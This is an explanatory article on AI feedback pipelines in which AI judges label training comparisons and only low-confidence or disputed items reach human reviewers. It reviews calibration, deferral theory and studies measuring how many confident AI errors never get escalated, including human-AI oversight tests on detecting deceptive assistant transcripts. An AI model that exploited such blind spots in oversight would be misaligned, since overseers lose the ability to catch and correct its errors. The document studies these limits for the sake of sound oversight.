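# Escalating only uncertain or disputed AI judgments to human reviewers, and the errors that never escalate

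## How an AI feedback pipeline decides which judgments a person sees

Confidence-based escalation divides the work of judging AI outputs between machines and people. Developers train language models partly on judgments about which of two answers is better, and they need very many of these judgments. An AI judge, a model that rates, compares or labels outputs, can supply most of them cheaply. Under escalation, the developer accepts the AI verdict when the judge's confidence is high, and sends a human reviewer the items on which confidence is low or two labellers disagree. People then spend their time where the machine is most likely to be wrong. Critics object that people never see verdicts that are both confident and wrong, and that the doubtful cases they do see are a poor guide to the rest.

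### From human labels to AI judges

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) outlines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. First, people rank several outputs of a language model. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings. A second model, the reward model, then learns from the rankings to score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

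The reward model usually rests on a simple formula. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the chance that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 points gives A about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. A wrong label therefore raises the score of whatever features the worse answer had, including when they appear in answers that nobody has compared. Scattered mistakes largely cancel out across a big dataset, but the language model learns from mistakes that the labeller makes every time, such as preferring answers with invented citations.

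In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in September 2026, Lambert (2025) estimates that one human preference costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. An AI judge therefore tends to repeat the same errors.

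Large-scale training on AI labels goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained it on the rewrites. For the reinforcement learning stage, Anthropic wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, one of which opens with the question "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" For each comparison, a feedback model received one principle drawn at random, a conversation and two candidate answers, (A) and (B). The probabilities it assigned to the two letters became the training label. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which Anthropic mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

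People judged helpfulness, and the feedback model made every judgment about harm. No pair was escalated to a person, whatever the model's confidence. Bai and colleagues describe this as a deliberate extreme, and they warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

AI feedback has since become common. According to Lambert, Anthropic still uses constitutional methods, and NVIDIA combines human preferences from the data company Scale AI with feedback from language models. In a newer practice, the AI judge scores each answer against a rubric, a checklist of criteria for that prompt, and the score is used directly as the reward. The judge scores answers during training, as the model produces them, which leaves little time to ask a person. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people.

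### The escalation rule

Let q be the judge's confidence in a verdict, a number between 0 and 1 meant to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. Let τ be a threshold that the developer picks. The pipeline accepts the verdict if q ≥ τ and otherwise sends the item to a person. An item whose AI verdict stands without human review is a kept item. A wrong verdict with q ≥ τ is a confident error.

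Here are ten invented comparisons with τ set at 0.80. The column for the better answer holds information that the developer would not have.

| Subject of the two answers | AI verdict | q | Better answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling an egg | A | 0.97 | A | kept, right |
| Summary of a news story | B | 0.95 | B | kept, right |
| Sorting a list in Python | A | 0.93 | A | kept, right |
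| Medicine dose for a child | B | 0.92 | A | kept, wrong |
| Translation of a letter | A | 0.88 | A | kept, right |
| Tax filing deadline | B | 0.84 | B | kept, right |
| Poem about rain | A | 0.71 | A | escalated |
| Question about picking locks | B | 0.62 | A | escalated |
| Causes of a border war | A | 0.58 | A | escalated |
| Advice to a grieving friend | B | 0.53 | A | escalated |

The judge alone is right on seven of the ten items. If a reviewer decides all four escalated items correctly, that rises to nine, with less than half the work of reviewing everything. The remaining error is about the medicine dose. To catch it with the same rule, the developer would have to raise τ above 0.92, and people would then review seven of the ten items.

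### Where the confidence figure comes from

The easiest way to get q is to ask the judge to give a figure, such as 85%, along with its verdict. Stated confidence works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. But the figure is generated text like the rest of the output, and nothing ensures that it matches how often the judge has been right.

Label probability measures confidence using the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers. The model generates text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece, so when the verdict is a single letter or digit, the developer can read the probability of each permitted answer. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) does this with ratings from 1 to 5. It computes the variance of the rating under these probabilities and sets confidence to 1/(1 + variance). Confidence is 1 if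 all the probability is on 4, and 0.5 if it is split evenly between 2 and 4, which gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The method only works where the provider discloses the probabilities, and Google did not disclose them for the Gemini model in the study.

This signal is much less useful when the model reasons before answering. When Bai and colleagues had the feedback model think step by step, its reasoning typically named the winner outright, so the probability it then gave each answer letter was close to 0 or 1. Training on those labels made the assistant's responses more extreme, so the team forced every probability into the range from 40% to 60%. By the formula above, this reduced the target score gap for a label of 0.99 from about 4.6 to about 0.4. The change helped training, but the clamped probabilities would be nearly useless for deciding what to escalate, because almost every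 verdict ends up with the same confidence. The problem has grown since 2022 because AI judges now more commonly write out their reasoning before choosing.

Repeated sampling avoids this problem. The developer runs the judge several times on the same item and uses the share of runs that give the most common verdict as the score. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, ran its judge 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs that failed an automatic format check, and used the share of the remaining runs that matched the majority. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used five runs. Five runs take less compute but give a coarser score, which can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1 when there are two possible verdicts. A judge that makes the same mistake in every run scores 1, however many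 runs there are.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right on nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher q than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

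A judge can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right verdicts from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two judges are each right on 80 of 100 comparisons. Judge X gives every verdict a confidence of 0.80. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold escalates either all 100 items or none. Judge Y gives its 80 right verdicts a confidence of 0.99 and its 20 wrong ones 0.90. It is badly calibrated, because every verdict at 0.90 is wrong, yet escalating verdicts below 0.95 sends people exactly the 20 errors.

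Escalation depends mainly on discrimination, which is moderate in real judges. The seven right and three wrong verdicts in the table above make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher q in 16 of them, for an AUROC of 0.76. Shi and colleagues measured 0.73 for the stated confidence of Anthropic's Sonnet model and 0.68 for Google's Gemini, on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans.

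Calibration is easier to fix than AUROC. With some labelled items, a developer can fit a curve that converts each raw confidence score into the accuracy observed at that score. But if the curve keeps the scores in the same order, the AUROC doesn't change. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling brought the scores closer to accuracy overall but did not necessarily separate right verdicts from wrong ones any better.

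Calibration does give τ a meaning. If the confidence scores are well calibrated, keeping only items at 0.95 or above should leave at most about one wrong label in twenty. But Shi and colleagues report that, even after rescaling, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 14 to 18 points within individual datasets, though calibration looked better when they pooled the datasets. A developer who calibrates on one mix of questions and then applies the threshold to another may keep far more errors than τ suggests.

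### Disagreement as a trigger

A pipeline can escalate an item to a person when a single judge's confidence is low. Alternatively, it can use a disagreement trigger, which escalates an item when two or more labellers give different verdicts. The labellers can be AI judges, people, or a mix, and a disagreement means something different in each case.

Two AI judges are the cheapest pair to compare, since a second verdict costs about as little as the first. Liu and colleagues had two judges rate each answer and flagged it when the ratings differed by more than a set fraction of the scale, 30% in their runs on medical questions. This rule flagged about 5% of answers with one pair of judges.

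Human labellers have disagreed since RLHF began, and developers have mostly handled this by voting or averaging. It is hard to know why labellers disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels express no settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Another reviewer can correct a careless label, but if the labellers hold different values, that reviewer only outvotes one of them.

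Escalating an item because a person and an AI judge disagree saves no labour on that item, since a person has already labelled it. This trigger is useful for checking a sample, or for data that people labelled earlier. The disagreement also doesn't show who is wrong. Across 3,957 items in the study by Shi and colleagues, committees of three people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, while Sonnet was right and the committee wrong on 15.5%. Automatically siding with the people would therefore have introduced slightly more errors than it corrected.

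### Evidence that developers route feedback this way

Researchers have published the parts of a system that sends only uncertain or disputed AI judgments to human reviewers, and have tested it. There is much less evidence that any developer relies on such a system for training feedback.

The closest published match to the rule above is the experiment by Jain and colleagues. They accepted the AI verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used human ratings otherwise. Of 1,918 sentences from real Gemini responses, 280 (about 15%) went to people. The paper presents this as a study of oversight methods and does not claim that Google trains Gemini on labels routed this way.

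*RLTHF* (2025) proposes a routing method for training data. A general-purpose language model labels everything, a reward model trained on those labels identifies the items that are hard to annotate, and human effort goes only to those. The method selects these items from the pattern of reward scores, without using the labelling model's own confidence. Lambert also cites research in which the best mix sends a set of challenging items to people and most of the data to AI judges, but he notes that industry practice is more opaque than the literature.

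Other published pipelines treat doubtful items differently. In Liu and colleagues' pipeline, an answer on which the two judges disagree has no effect on the training update. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, escalate from a cheap AI judge to a more expensive one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset built by people and models together, nearly reverses the escalation rule. Its annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide.

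None of these works documents a developer using a confidence threshold to choose which training judgments people see for a released model. A developer could still run such a system and describe it in its own technical report, or not describe it at all.

### The objection in four premises

The case against escalation combines several claims that need separate evidence.

1. Some errors are confident. A threshold catches only those errors whose confidence lies below it, and Shi and colleagues note that routing by confidence may exclude "confidently wrong model answers" from human review.

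2. Judges can share errors, so disagreement does not expose them. A second AI judge helps only where it is right and the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI judges mostly repeat one another's most confident errors, and two models that agree on a wrong verdict trigger nothing.

3. Reviewers who see only escalated items cannot infer the rest. In the table above the reviewer finds two errors in a queue of four. That queue would look the same if the six kept items held no errors or six. The reviewer has no view of the base distribution, the full range of outputs and verdicts in the proportions in which they occur.

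4. People handed only hard cases judge them badly. The worry is that someone who meets nothing but borderline items, without the ordinary ones around them, loses practice and a sense of what normal looks like. Critics compare this person with a pilot who suddenly gets control back from an autopilot.

If the first three premises hold, wrong labels enter the training data and the people reviewing the queue see no sign of them. That conclusion doesn't depend on the fourth premise, which casts doubt on the labels people do review and could be true even if the judge never made a confident error.

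The first premise is very hard to deny as stated, since no judge can perfectly tell right labels from wrong ones. How much it matters depends on how many errors get through. A threshold that let through one wrong label in a thousand would still leave cleaner data than most human labelling. But if the same mistake regularly got through, the next model would learn it.

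## The case for sending people only the uncertain items

A developer who can afford human review of only one item in seven must leave the other six unreviewed. Any way of choosing items will miss some errors, so escalating the ones the AI judge is least confident about only has to work better than other uses of the same review hours. The argument for it is that an hour of review is most useful on items the judge is likely to get wrong and a person is likely to get right.

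### Where a human review gains most

For an item x, let a(x) be the probability that the AI verdict is right and h(x) the probability that a person's verdict is right. Escalating the item changes the expected number of right labels by

g(x) = h(x) − a(x).

If people have time for B reviews, the developer's total expected gain is the sum of g(x) over the items they review. The developer maximizes this sum by sending people the items with the largest g(x) first, stopping after B items or when g(x) reaches zero. Any other selection would replace an item with one that has a smaller gain. If each review costs c times as much as one wrong label, the developer stops when g(x) falls to c instead of zero.

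The AI's confidence q serves as an estimate of a(x). If people have the same accuracy h on every item, the gain is largest where q is lowest, and the rule is to escalate when q < h − c, which is the threshold rule with τ = h − c. If people are right 90% of the time and a review costs a tenth as much as a wrong label, τ is 0.80.

The idea is much older than language models. In work on machines that read characters, Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based model of classifiers that can abstain. In its simplest form, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed d. Keeping a verdict that has probability q of being correct costs 1 − q on average, so the machine should reject when q < 1 − d. If a rejected item goes to a person, d is the person's error rate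 plus the cost of the review, (1 − h) + c, and the threshold is again h − c.

People aren't equally accurate on every item, so escalating only the items the AI is unsure about can miss those where review would help most. Suppose the AI is 55% likely to be right on one question and a person 50%, while on another the AI is 80% likely to be right and a person 97%. An AI confidence threshold of 0.75 escalates the first question, where review makes a correct answer slightly less likely, but not the second, where review would make one much more likely.

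Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a system to decide whether it or a person should answer, using data about both. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), compared it with plain rejection for three types of human decision-maker. At the same rate of deferral, the model that learned to defer was more accurate because it adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. The best versions also outperformed either the decision-maker or the machine alone.

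Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), showed how to train such a system using only samples of the expert's decisions. One part gives verdicts and another decides whether to defer. The natural objective is to minimise the number of wrong final verdicts, but ordinary training can't do this directly because that number changes in jumps. They replaced it with a smooth function that is consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the best deferral rule. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a general penalty for deferring, α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β, where β is the fixed penalty for asking the expert. With α = 1, the system should defer when h(x) − a(x) > β, which is the rule derived above.

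### What the argument assumes

The derivation is short because it takes several things for granted.

- Confidence tracks accuracy. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A judge that is overconfident only when it calls a sentence accurate would need a higher threshold for that verdict.
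- People hold up better than the AI on the items where the AI is unsure. If a question is hard for everyone, low confidence says little about who should answer it. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argue that good automation depends on estimating both human and algorithmic error case by case. A confidence threshold estimates only the algorithm's.
- Every wrong label costs the same. A wrong medicine dose is obviously worse than a poor verdict on a poem. In training data, a repeated mistake also does more harm than the same number of scattered ones.
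- Reviewers are equally good whatever the system sends or shows them. Jain and colleagues criticise the standard theory for treating people as fixed, when practice and AI assistance both change their accuracy.
- The developer has trustworthy labels for some items like the ones it will route. Otherwise it has no way to set τ.

Escalation works even if none of this holds exactly, as long as reviewers correct more AI verdicts than they make wrong, by enough to justify their time.

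### A gain of 1.6 points in fact-checking

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues is the best evidence for routing. Their AI judge splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and rates the sentence. High-quality human raters supplied the reference labels for the 1,918 sentences. The reviewers were 475 members of Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and nobody had screened them for fact-checking skill. They rated every sentence an average of about 5.5 times, so the team could work out afterwards what any escalation threshold would have produced.

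The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human ratings and 80.6% for a majority vote among the people who rated a sentence. A developer going by those figures alone would use the AI for everything.

The human majority was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences at or below the threshold of 0.62. The AI was right on only 60.5% of them, compared with about 88% of the full set. Using the human verdicts for these sentences adds about 30 correct labels and raises accuracy on the full set to 89.3%. If people had instead decided 280 randomly chosen sentences, the set would have lost about 20 correct labels on average, because people were seven points less accurate than the AI overall.

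The gain over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012). It is probably slightly overstated, because the team picked 0.62 from a small group of thresholds at which accuracy peaked on the same 1,918 sentences used to measure the gain. But the hybrid was more accurate than the AI alone over a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the result doesn't depend on one particular threshold.

The team then tried to improve reviewers' accuracy on the escalated sentences. In ten parallel experiments, one group worked unaided and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Showing only search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Reviewers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided reviewers when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and were no more accurate overall. For reviewers who saw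 only the evidence, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong.

A further round collected enough evidence-assisted ratings for a majority vote. That vote was right on 84.5% of the escalated sentences, which raised the hybrid's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the extra two points may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later wave, when the raters had become better at the task, the evidence no longer helped.

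### Saving effort on preference labels

Fact-checking has reference answers that don't depend on the reviewer, but with preference labels, the human choice is often what the developer wants to predict. If the developer treats that choice as right by definition, h(x) is 1, the gain from a review is the AI's chance of being wrong, and the problem becomes the one Chow solved.

Researchers report large savings from routing preference labels on this basis. RLTHF, which picks out hard items from the pattern of reward scores, reportedly matched the results of full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on any given mix of human and AI labels, then chose the mix with the best prediction. Reward models trained on that mix beat those trained on only human or only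 AI labels. The prompts that gained most from human labels were of moderate complexity or raised moderate safety concerns. This result fits the derivation better than it fits a rule of sending people the hardest items, since people may get those wrong too.

Treating the reviewer as right by definition is risky, though, because the reviewer is usually not the user. For Attune, one of the datasets in the study by Shi and colleagues, raters judged which of two replies the original participant in a conversation preferred. Committees of three raters matched that person's choice on 46% of 412 test pairs, which is no better than guessing. Raters didn't see the earlier conversation, so the figure probably understates what people can do. But reviewers of escalated pairs may often lack the same context. Routing didn't help on this dataset with either AI model.

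### Two tests on wider sets of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the fact-checking result carries over to other work. They assembled questions on specialist knowledge, factual search, long documents and deception. The deception task was to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and 420 people recruited through Prolific provided the human answers. The researchers used 40% of the items to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and scored the results on the other 952.

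The AI was right on 68.9% of those items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing methods reached 69.3%, a gain of about four items. Xu and colleagues give three reasons for the small gain. First, the AI was much more accurate than people on average. Second, its confidence was a weak guide to where people would do better, and on the deception tasks every confidence measure they tried had an AUROC of about 0.50. Third, people also got many of the AI's missed questions wrong. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 percentage points.

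The study can't rule out a gain like the one in fact-checking. Its planning estimate, based on the earlier result, was that detecting such an effect would take 1,500 items, but the final comparison used 952. The paper estimates the chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points at about 5%.

Shi and colleagues ran a larger test that gave routing more room to succeed. They chose safety-relevant tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, and excluded datasets that were too easy for a model. The final 3,957 items came from eight datasets and covered facts, reasoning, bias, preferences, unsafe plans for household robots, and deception. Three people rated each item unaided, and three more rated it under each of two forms of AI assistance, for 35,613 judgments in all.

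Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. A perfect router, which would pick the right answer whenever either the committee or Sonnet had it, would reach 78.0%, nearly 13 points above Sonnet alone. No real system can do that, since it would need to know the answers, but the gap shows that people and the AI made many of their errors on different items.

The real routers recovered almost none of it. The team tested three policies: take the more confident side's answer, use the person's answer when AI confidence falls below a threshold, or predict each side's correctness from both confidence scores. For each of 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing, they kept the policy that scored best on the test items, which favours routing. The result still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person or the AI alone.

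The threshold fitted for Gemini sent 54 of 3,163 test items to people and recovered 15 of the 418 answers that people had right and Gemini had wrong. Using the answer from whichever was more confident, the person or Gemini, recovered 86. But that policy's net gain over Gemini alone was only about 28 items, so it must also have replaced nearly 60 right AI answers with wrong human ones.

AI assistance made human raters less useful to a router. When raters saw Sonnet's three leading candidate answers, the committees' accuracy on the questions Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A method that had Gemini break questions into subtasks produced a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though it slightly raised overall human accuracy. The groups compared were recruited separately, without confirmed random assignment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both kinds of assistance showed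 raters the AI's proposed answers, which had misled reviewers in the fact-checking experiments.

### Why fact-checking gained and most other tasks did not

The results differ partly because the studies measured performance differently. The 0.3-point loss is an average that gives a dataset of 58 test items the same weight as one of 1,227. It includes the assisted raters, and it compares each router with people wherever people were the better source. Jain and colleagues used unaided raters and a single pool of items, and compared their hybrid with the AI alone. The results look more similar when the studies are scored that way.

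| Study | Test items | AI alone | People alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | 3,163 | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% |

The row for Shi and colleagues uses the simplest policy, which takes the more confident side. Its gain of 0.9 points, or about 29 items, comes essentially all from two datasets of factual questions, CulturalBench and FACTS. The gains and losses on the other six datasets cancel out. With Gemini, the pooled gain is also 0.9 points and comes almost entirely from factual questions. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the clearest improvement from unaided people was also on factual search, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%. That is only three items out of 180, but it is the same size as the gain in the original experiment.

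Routing seems to help with factual questions more reliably than with anything else tested so far. A likely reason is that a person with a search engine can find evidence the AI missed or misread, while a person judging a subtle deception has only the transcript the AI has already read. CulturalBench is weaker evidence for routing than it looks. Each question has several proposed answers, usually with exactly one true, and people often beat the AI because it had marked more than one as true. A developer could correct much of that with a better prompt.

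Each side's accuracy on low-confidence items explains more. In the fact-checking study, the AI was seven points more accurate than the human majority on the full set. On the escalated sentences, the AI's accuracy was 27 points lower and the majority's only nine points lower, so people were more accurate there and could improve on the AI's judgments. Xu and colleagues also found a larger drop for the AI on 122 test items where its confidence was low, 31 points compared with about 15 for people. But the AI had started 19 points ahead, so people were still no better than the AI on these harder questions, with the human majority at 35.2% and the AI at 37.7%.

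Even when people and AI are equally accurate overall, people may not do better on the items where the AI has low confidence. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When Sonnet and the human committee disagreed on these items in CulturalBench, the committee was right 33 times and Sonnet 17. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right 17 times and the committee 11. Sonnet's confidence was equally low in both cases, so using a single threshold to send items to people would help on CulturalBench and hurt on the puzzles.

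Jain and colleagues chose one threshold for one task. Shi and colleagues fitted each threshold to a mixture of datasets and applied it to all eight, including two that had contributed no training items. This is a harder test, and probably closer to what a developer faces when an AI judge handles material as varied as recipes and contracts. Separate thresholds do not fully solve the problem, however, since Xu and colleagues fitted theirs separately for each dataset or group of similar datasets and still gained very little.

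The theory's remedy is to learn where people do better than the AI, instead of inferring it from the AI's doubts. Shi and colleagues tried a version of this with Qwen, an open model whose internal states they could read. They trained a router on 794 questions to predict from the question alone whether a person would beat the model. The router sent 95.8% of the more than 3,000 test questions to people, and the combined system got 13 more right than people did alone. It scored above both people and Qwen on two of the eight datasets, the reasoning puzzles and a deception test, and tied with or fell below the better of them on the other six. With so few training questions, this is a weak test of learning to defer, but it suggests that the method needs far more paired human and AI answers than most teams have collected.

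The choice of reviewer also matters. All three studies used members of the public, and Xu and colleagues note that the results might differ if experts reviewed specialist questions. An expert who is right 90% of the time on the items an AI finds hard would make escalation worthwhile even with mediocre confidence scores. Experts also cost more, which raises c and lowers the threshold at which a review is worth paying for.

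Before building anything, a developer can check much of this by having the intended reviewers judge a few hundred low-confidence items that have trustworthy labels, then comparing their accuracy with the AI's. In the fact-checking study, 280 items were enough to show a clear human advantage. If the reviewers are no more accurate than the AI on the developer's items, moving the threshold won't help much, and the money would be better spent on other reviewers or a better way of choosing which items to send them.

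## Confident errors that a threshold never escalates

Better reviewers improve only the labels escalated to them. If the people in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues had judged every escalated sentence correctly, the hybrid would still have reached only about 93.5% accuracy, because the rule accepted roughly 125 wrong AI verdicts without human review. Almost any threshold misses some errors like these, and the number depends on the judge and the material. In recent measurements on preference pairs, between about a tenth and two thirds of a judge's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

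### The share of errors that people never see

By Bayes' rule, the share of a judge's errors that an escalation rule keeps is

P(q ≥ τ | wrong) = P(q ≥ τ) · P(wrong | q ≥ τ) / P(wrong).

P(q ≥ τ) is the fraction of items the rule keeps, P(wrong | q ≥ τ) is the error rate among those items, and P(wrong) is the judge's overall error rate. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the two error rates are equal and cancel out. A rule that keeps 85% of the items then keeps 85% of the errors, which is no better than choosing items for review at random.

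Good calibration lowers the share of errors that never escalate but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge compares 2,000 pairs of answers, with a confidence of 0.95 on 1,700 of them and 0.65 on the other 300. If the threshold τ is 0.80, people review only the 300. The judge is wrong on 35% of those, or 105 pairs, and on 5% of the 1,700, or 85 pairs. So 85 of the 190 errors, about 45%, never reach a reviewer.

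In this example, reviewing the 15% of pairs below the threshold reaches 55% of the errors, while reviewing a random 15% would reach about 15% of them. But verdicts with a calibrated confidence of 95% are still wrong one time in twenty, and there are many of them. For any calibrated judge, the expected number of errors among the items not escalated is the sum of 1 − q over those items, where q is the judge's confidence in each verdict. That sum is zero only if every q is exactly 1.

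The share can also mislead if a developer looks at it alone. Suppose a new version of the judge is right on 75% of the doubtful pairs instead of 65%. It now makes 160 errors in total, and the rule keeps the same 85, so the share rises from 45% to 53% although no label has become worse. The share measures the fraction of the judge's errors that reviewers never see. The error rate among kept items, which is 5% in both versions, is a better guide to the quality of the training data.

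### What stayed hidden when routing worked

The fact-checking study is a good place to apply the formula because routing succeeded there. The AI was 87.7% accurate on 1,918 sentences, so it made about 236 errors. About 111 of them were among the 280 escalated sentences, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time. The remaining 125, or 53% of the errors, were above the threshold, so a developer using the rule would never have shown them to a person. These error counts are calculated from the rounded percentages that Jain and colleagues report.

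The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences the rule kept, which is respectable. But most of its errors still never reached a human reviewer, because the rule kept 1,638 sentences and escalated only 280.

These confident errors also limited how much better reviewing could help. The hybrid with unassisted reviewers got about 205 sentences wrong, 125 through the AI's confident errors and 80 through mistakes by the human majority. Giving reviewers search results and quotations cut the majority's mistakes to about 43, but the AI's 125 confident errors remained and then made up about three quarters of the hybrid's errors.

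Jain and colleagues could have raised the threshold to send more of the AI's errors to human reviewers, but these reviewers would have introduced more errors than they corrected. On the sentences above the threshold, the human majority was right about 82% of the time, ten percentage points less than the AI. The rule that produced the most accurate labels therefore left more than half of the AI's errors in place, and a developer with the same reviewers would have been right to choose it.

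### How often AI judges are confidently wrong

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed count of confident errors. JEV is a commercial judge from TypeSafe that returns a verdict and a probability for each permitted label, and writes no text. Li and colleagues compared it with sixteen other judges and built a pipeline that sends its doubtful verdicts to a stronger AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6. No person takes part in that pipeline, but the confidence measurements are still relevant to human review, because a confident error never reaches the second judge, whether that judge is a person or an AI.

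The clearest comparison uses two sets of preference pairs, RewardBench and JudgeBench. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench is harder, and its questions on knowledge, logic, mathematics and code have objectively right answers. The study reports each judge's accuracy and the percentage of its errors made with a confidence of 0.9 or more. The approximate counts below are calculated from those figures.

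| Judge | Benchmark | Errors | Errors at q ≥ 0.9 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | RewardBench (1,500 pairs) | 113 | 24 | 21% |
| GPT-6 | RewardBench | 113 | 46 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | RewardBench | 86 | 45 | 53% |
| JEV | JudgeBench (350 pairs) | 75 | 9 | 12% |
| GPT-6 | JudgeBench | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | JudgeBench | 44 | 30 | 68% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the three on RewardBench, but more than half of its errors there would have passed a confidence threshold of 0.9. A developer who chose it for its accuracy would therefore gain little from escalation. The share of errors that are confident needs to be read alongside their number. On JudgeBench, 25% of GPT-6's errors were confident, compared with 12% of JEV's, but GPT-6 made fewer confident errors in total.

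Part of the difference between judges may come from how they express confidence. JEV returns a probability for each label as part of its output. The general-purpose models stated probabilities when asked, without first writing out any reasoning, and most ran at a low reasoning setting. Asking for their confidence differently might well change their numbers.

Li and colleagues conclude that a confidence threshold would escalate most of JEV's preference mistakes, and their main test supports this. They fixed a threshold of 0.9 in advance and applied it to 1,610 new pairs, showing JEV each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The rule escalated 31.5% of the pairs, which contained 85% of JEV's errors. This is a far larger share of the errors than in the fact-checking study, but the rule also escalated twice the share of items.

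Catching most of the errors costs more on harder material. The team chose two new workloads on which JEV was weak, fitted a threshold for each on 100 labelled pairs (0.95 and 0.99), and ran the pipeline live on the other 570. The pipeline caught 93% of JEV's errors and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs. This was still cheaper than using GPT-6 alone, which cost about $17 per 1,000 pairs. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more, so having people review 740 of every 1,000 pairs would cost at least $740. A developer with human reviewers would therefore be under much more pressure to lower the threshold and accept the missed errors.

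A confidence threshold can catch some errors only by escalating every item. Across 4,850 items from three benchmarks, JEV reported a confidence of exactly 1 on 2,332, and about 2% of those verdicts were wrong according to the benchmark labels. No threshold can separate these errors from the correct verdicts, because both have the maximum confidence.

### Errors that are really bad labels

Some verdicts counted as confident errors are correct, and the benchmark's label is wrong. In HaluEval, the study's third benchmark, the judge decides whether given evidence supports an answer. Among verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more, JEV's differed from the labels on 171 of 2,491 answers and GPT-6's on 296 of 2,883. If the labels were all correct, escalating only verdicts below 0.9 would miss about 85% of GPT-6's errors on the benchmark.

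A member of the team then checked the disputed answers in a sample of 240 without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. With the labels corrected, JEV's errors in the sample fell from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4. In 24 of the 26 cases where both judges had been marked wrong, the evidence did not support the benchmark's label.

Wrong labels distort the share of errors that are never escalated more than they distort overall accuracy. When a clear-cut item has the wrong label, a good AI judge will give the correct verdict with high confidence, and the benchmark will count it as an error that a threshold can't catch. The estimate of 125 hidden errors in fact-checking may be too high for the same reason, since its reference labels also come from human raters, though good ones. If 1% of the labels on the unescalated sentences were wrong and the AI had been right each time, the share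 of errors that were never escalated would drop from 53% to about 50%.

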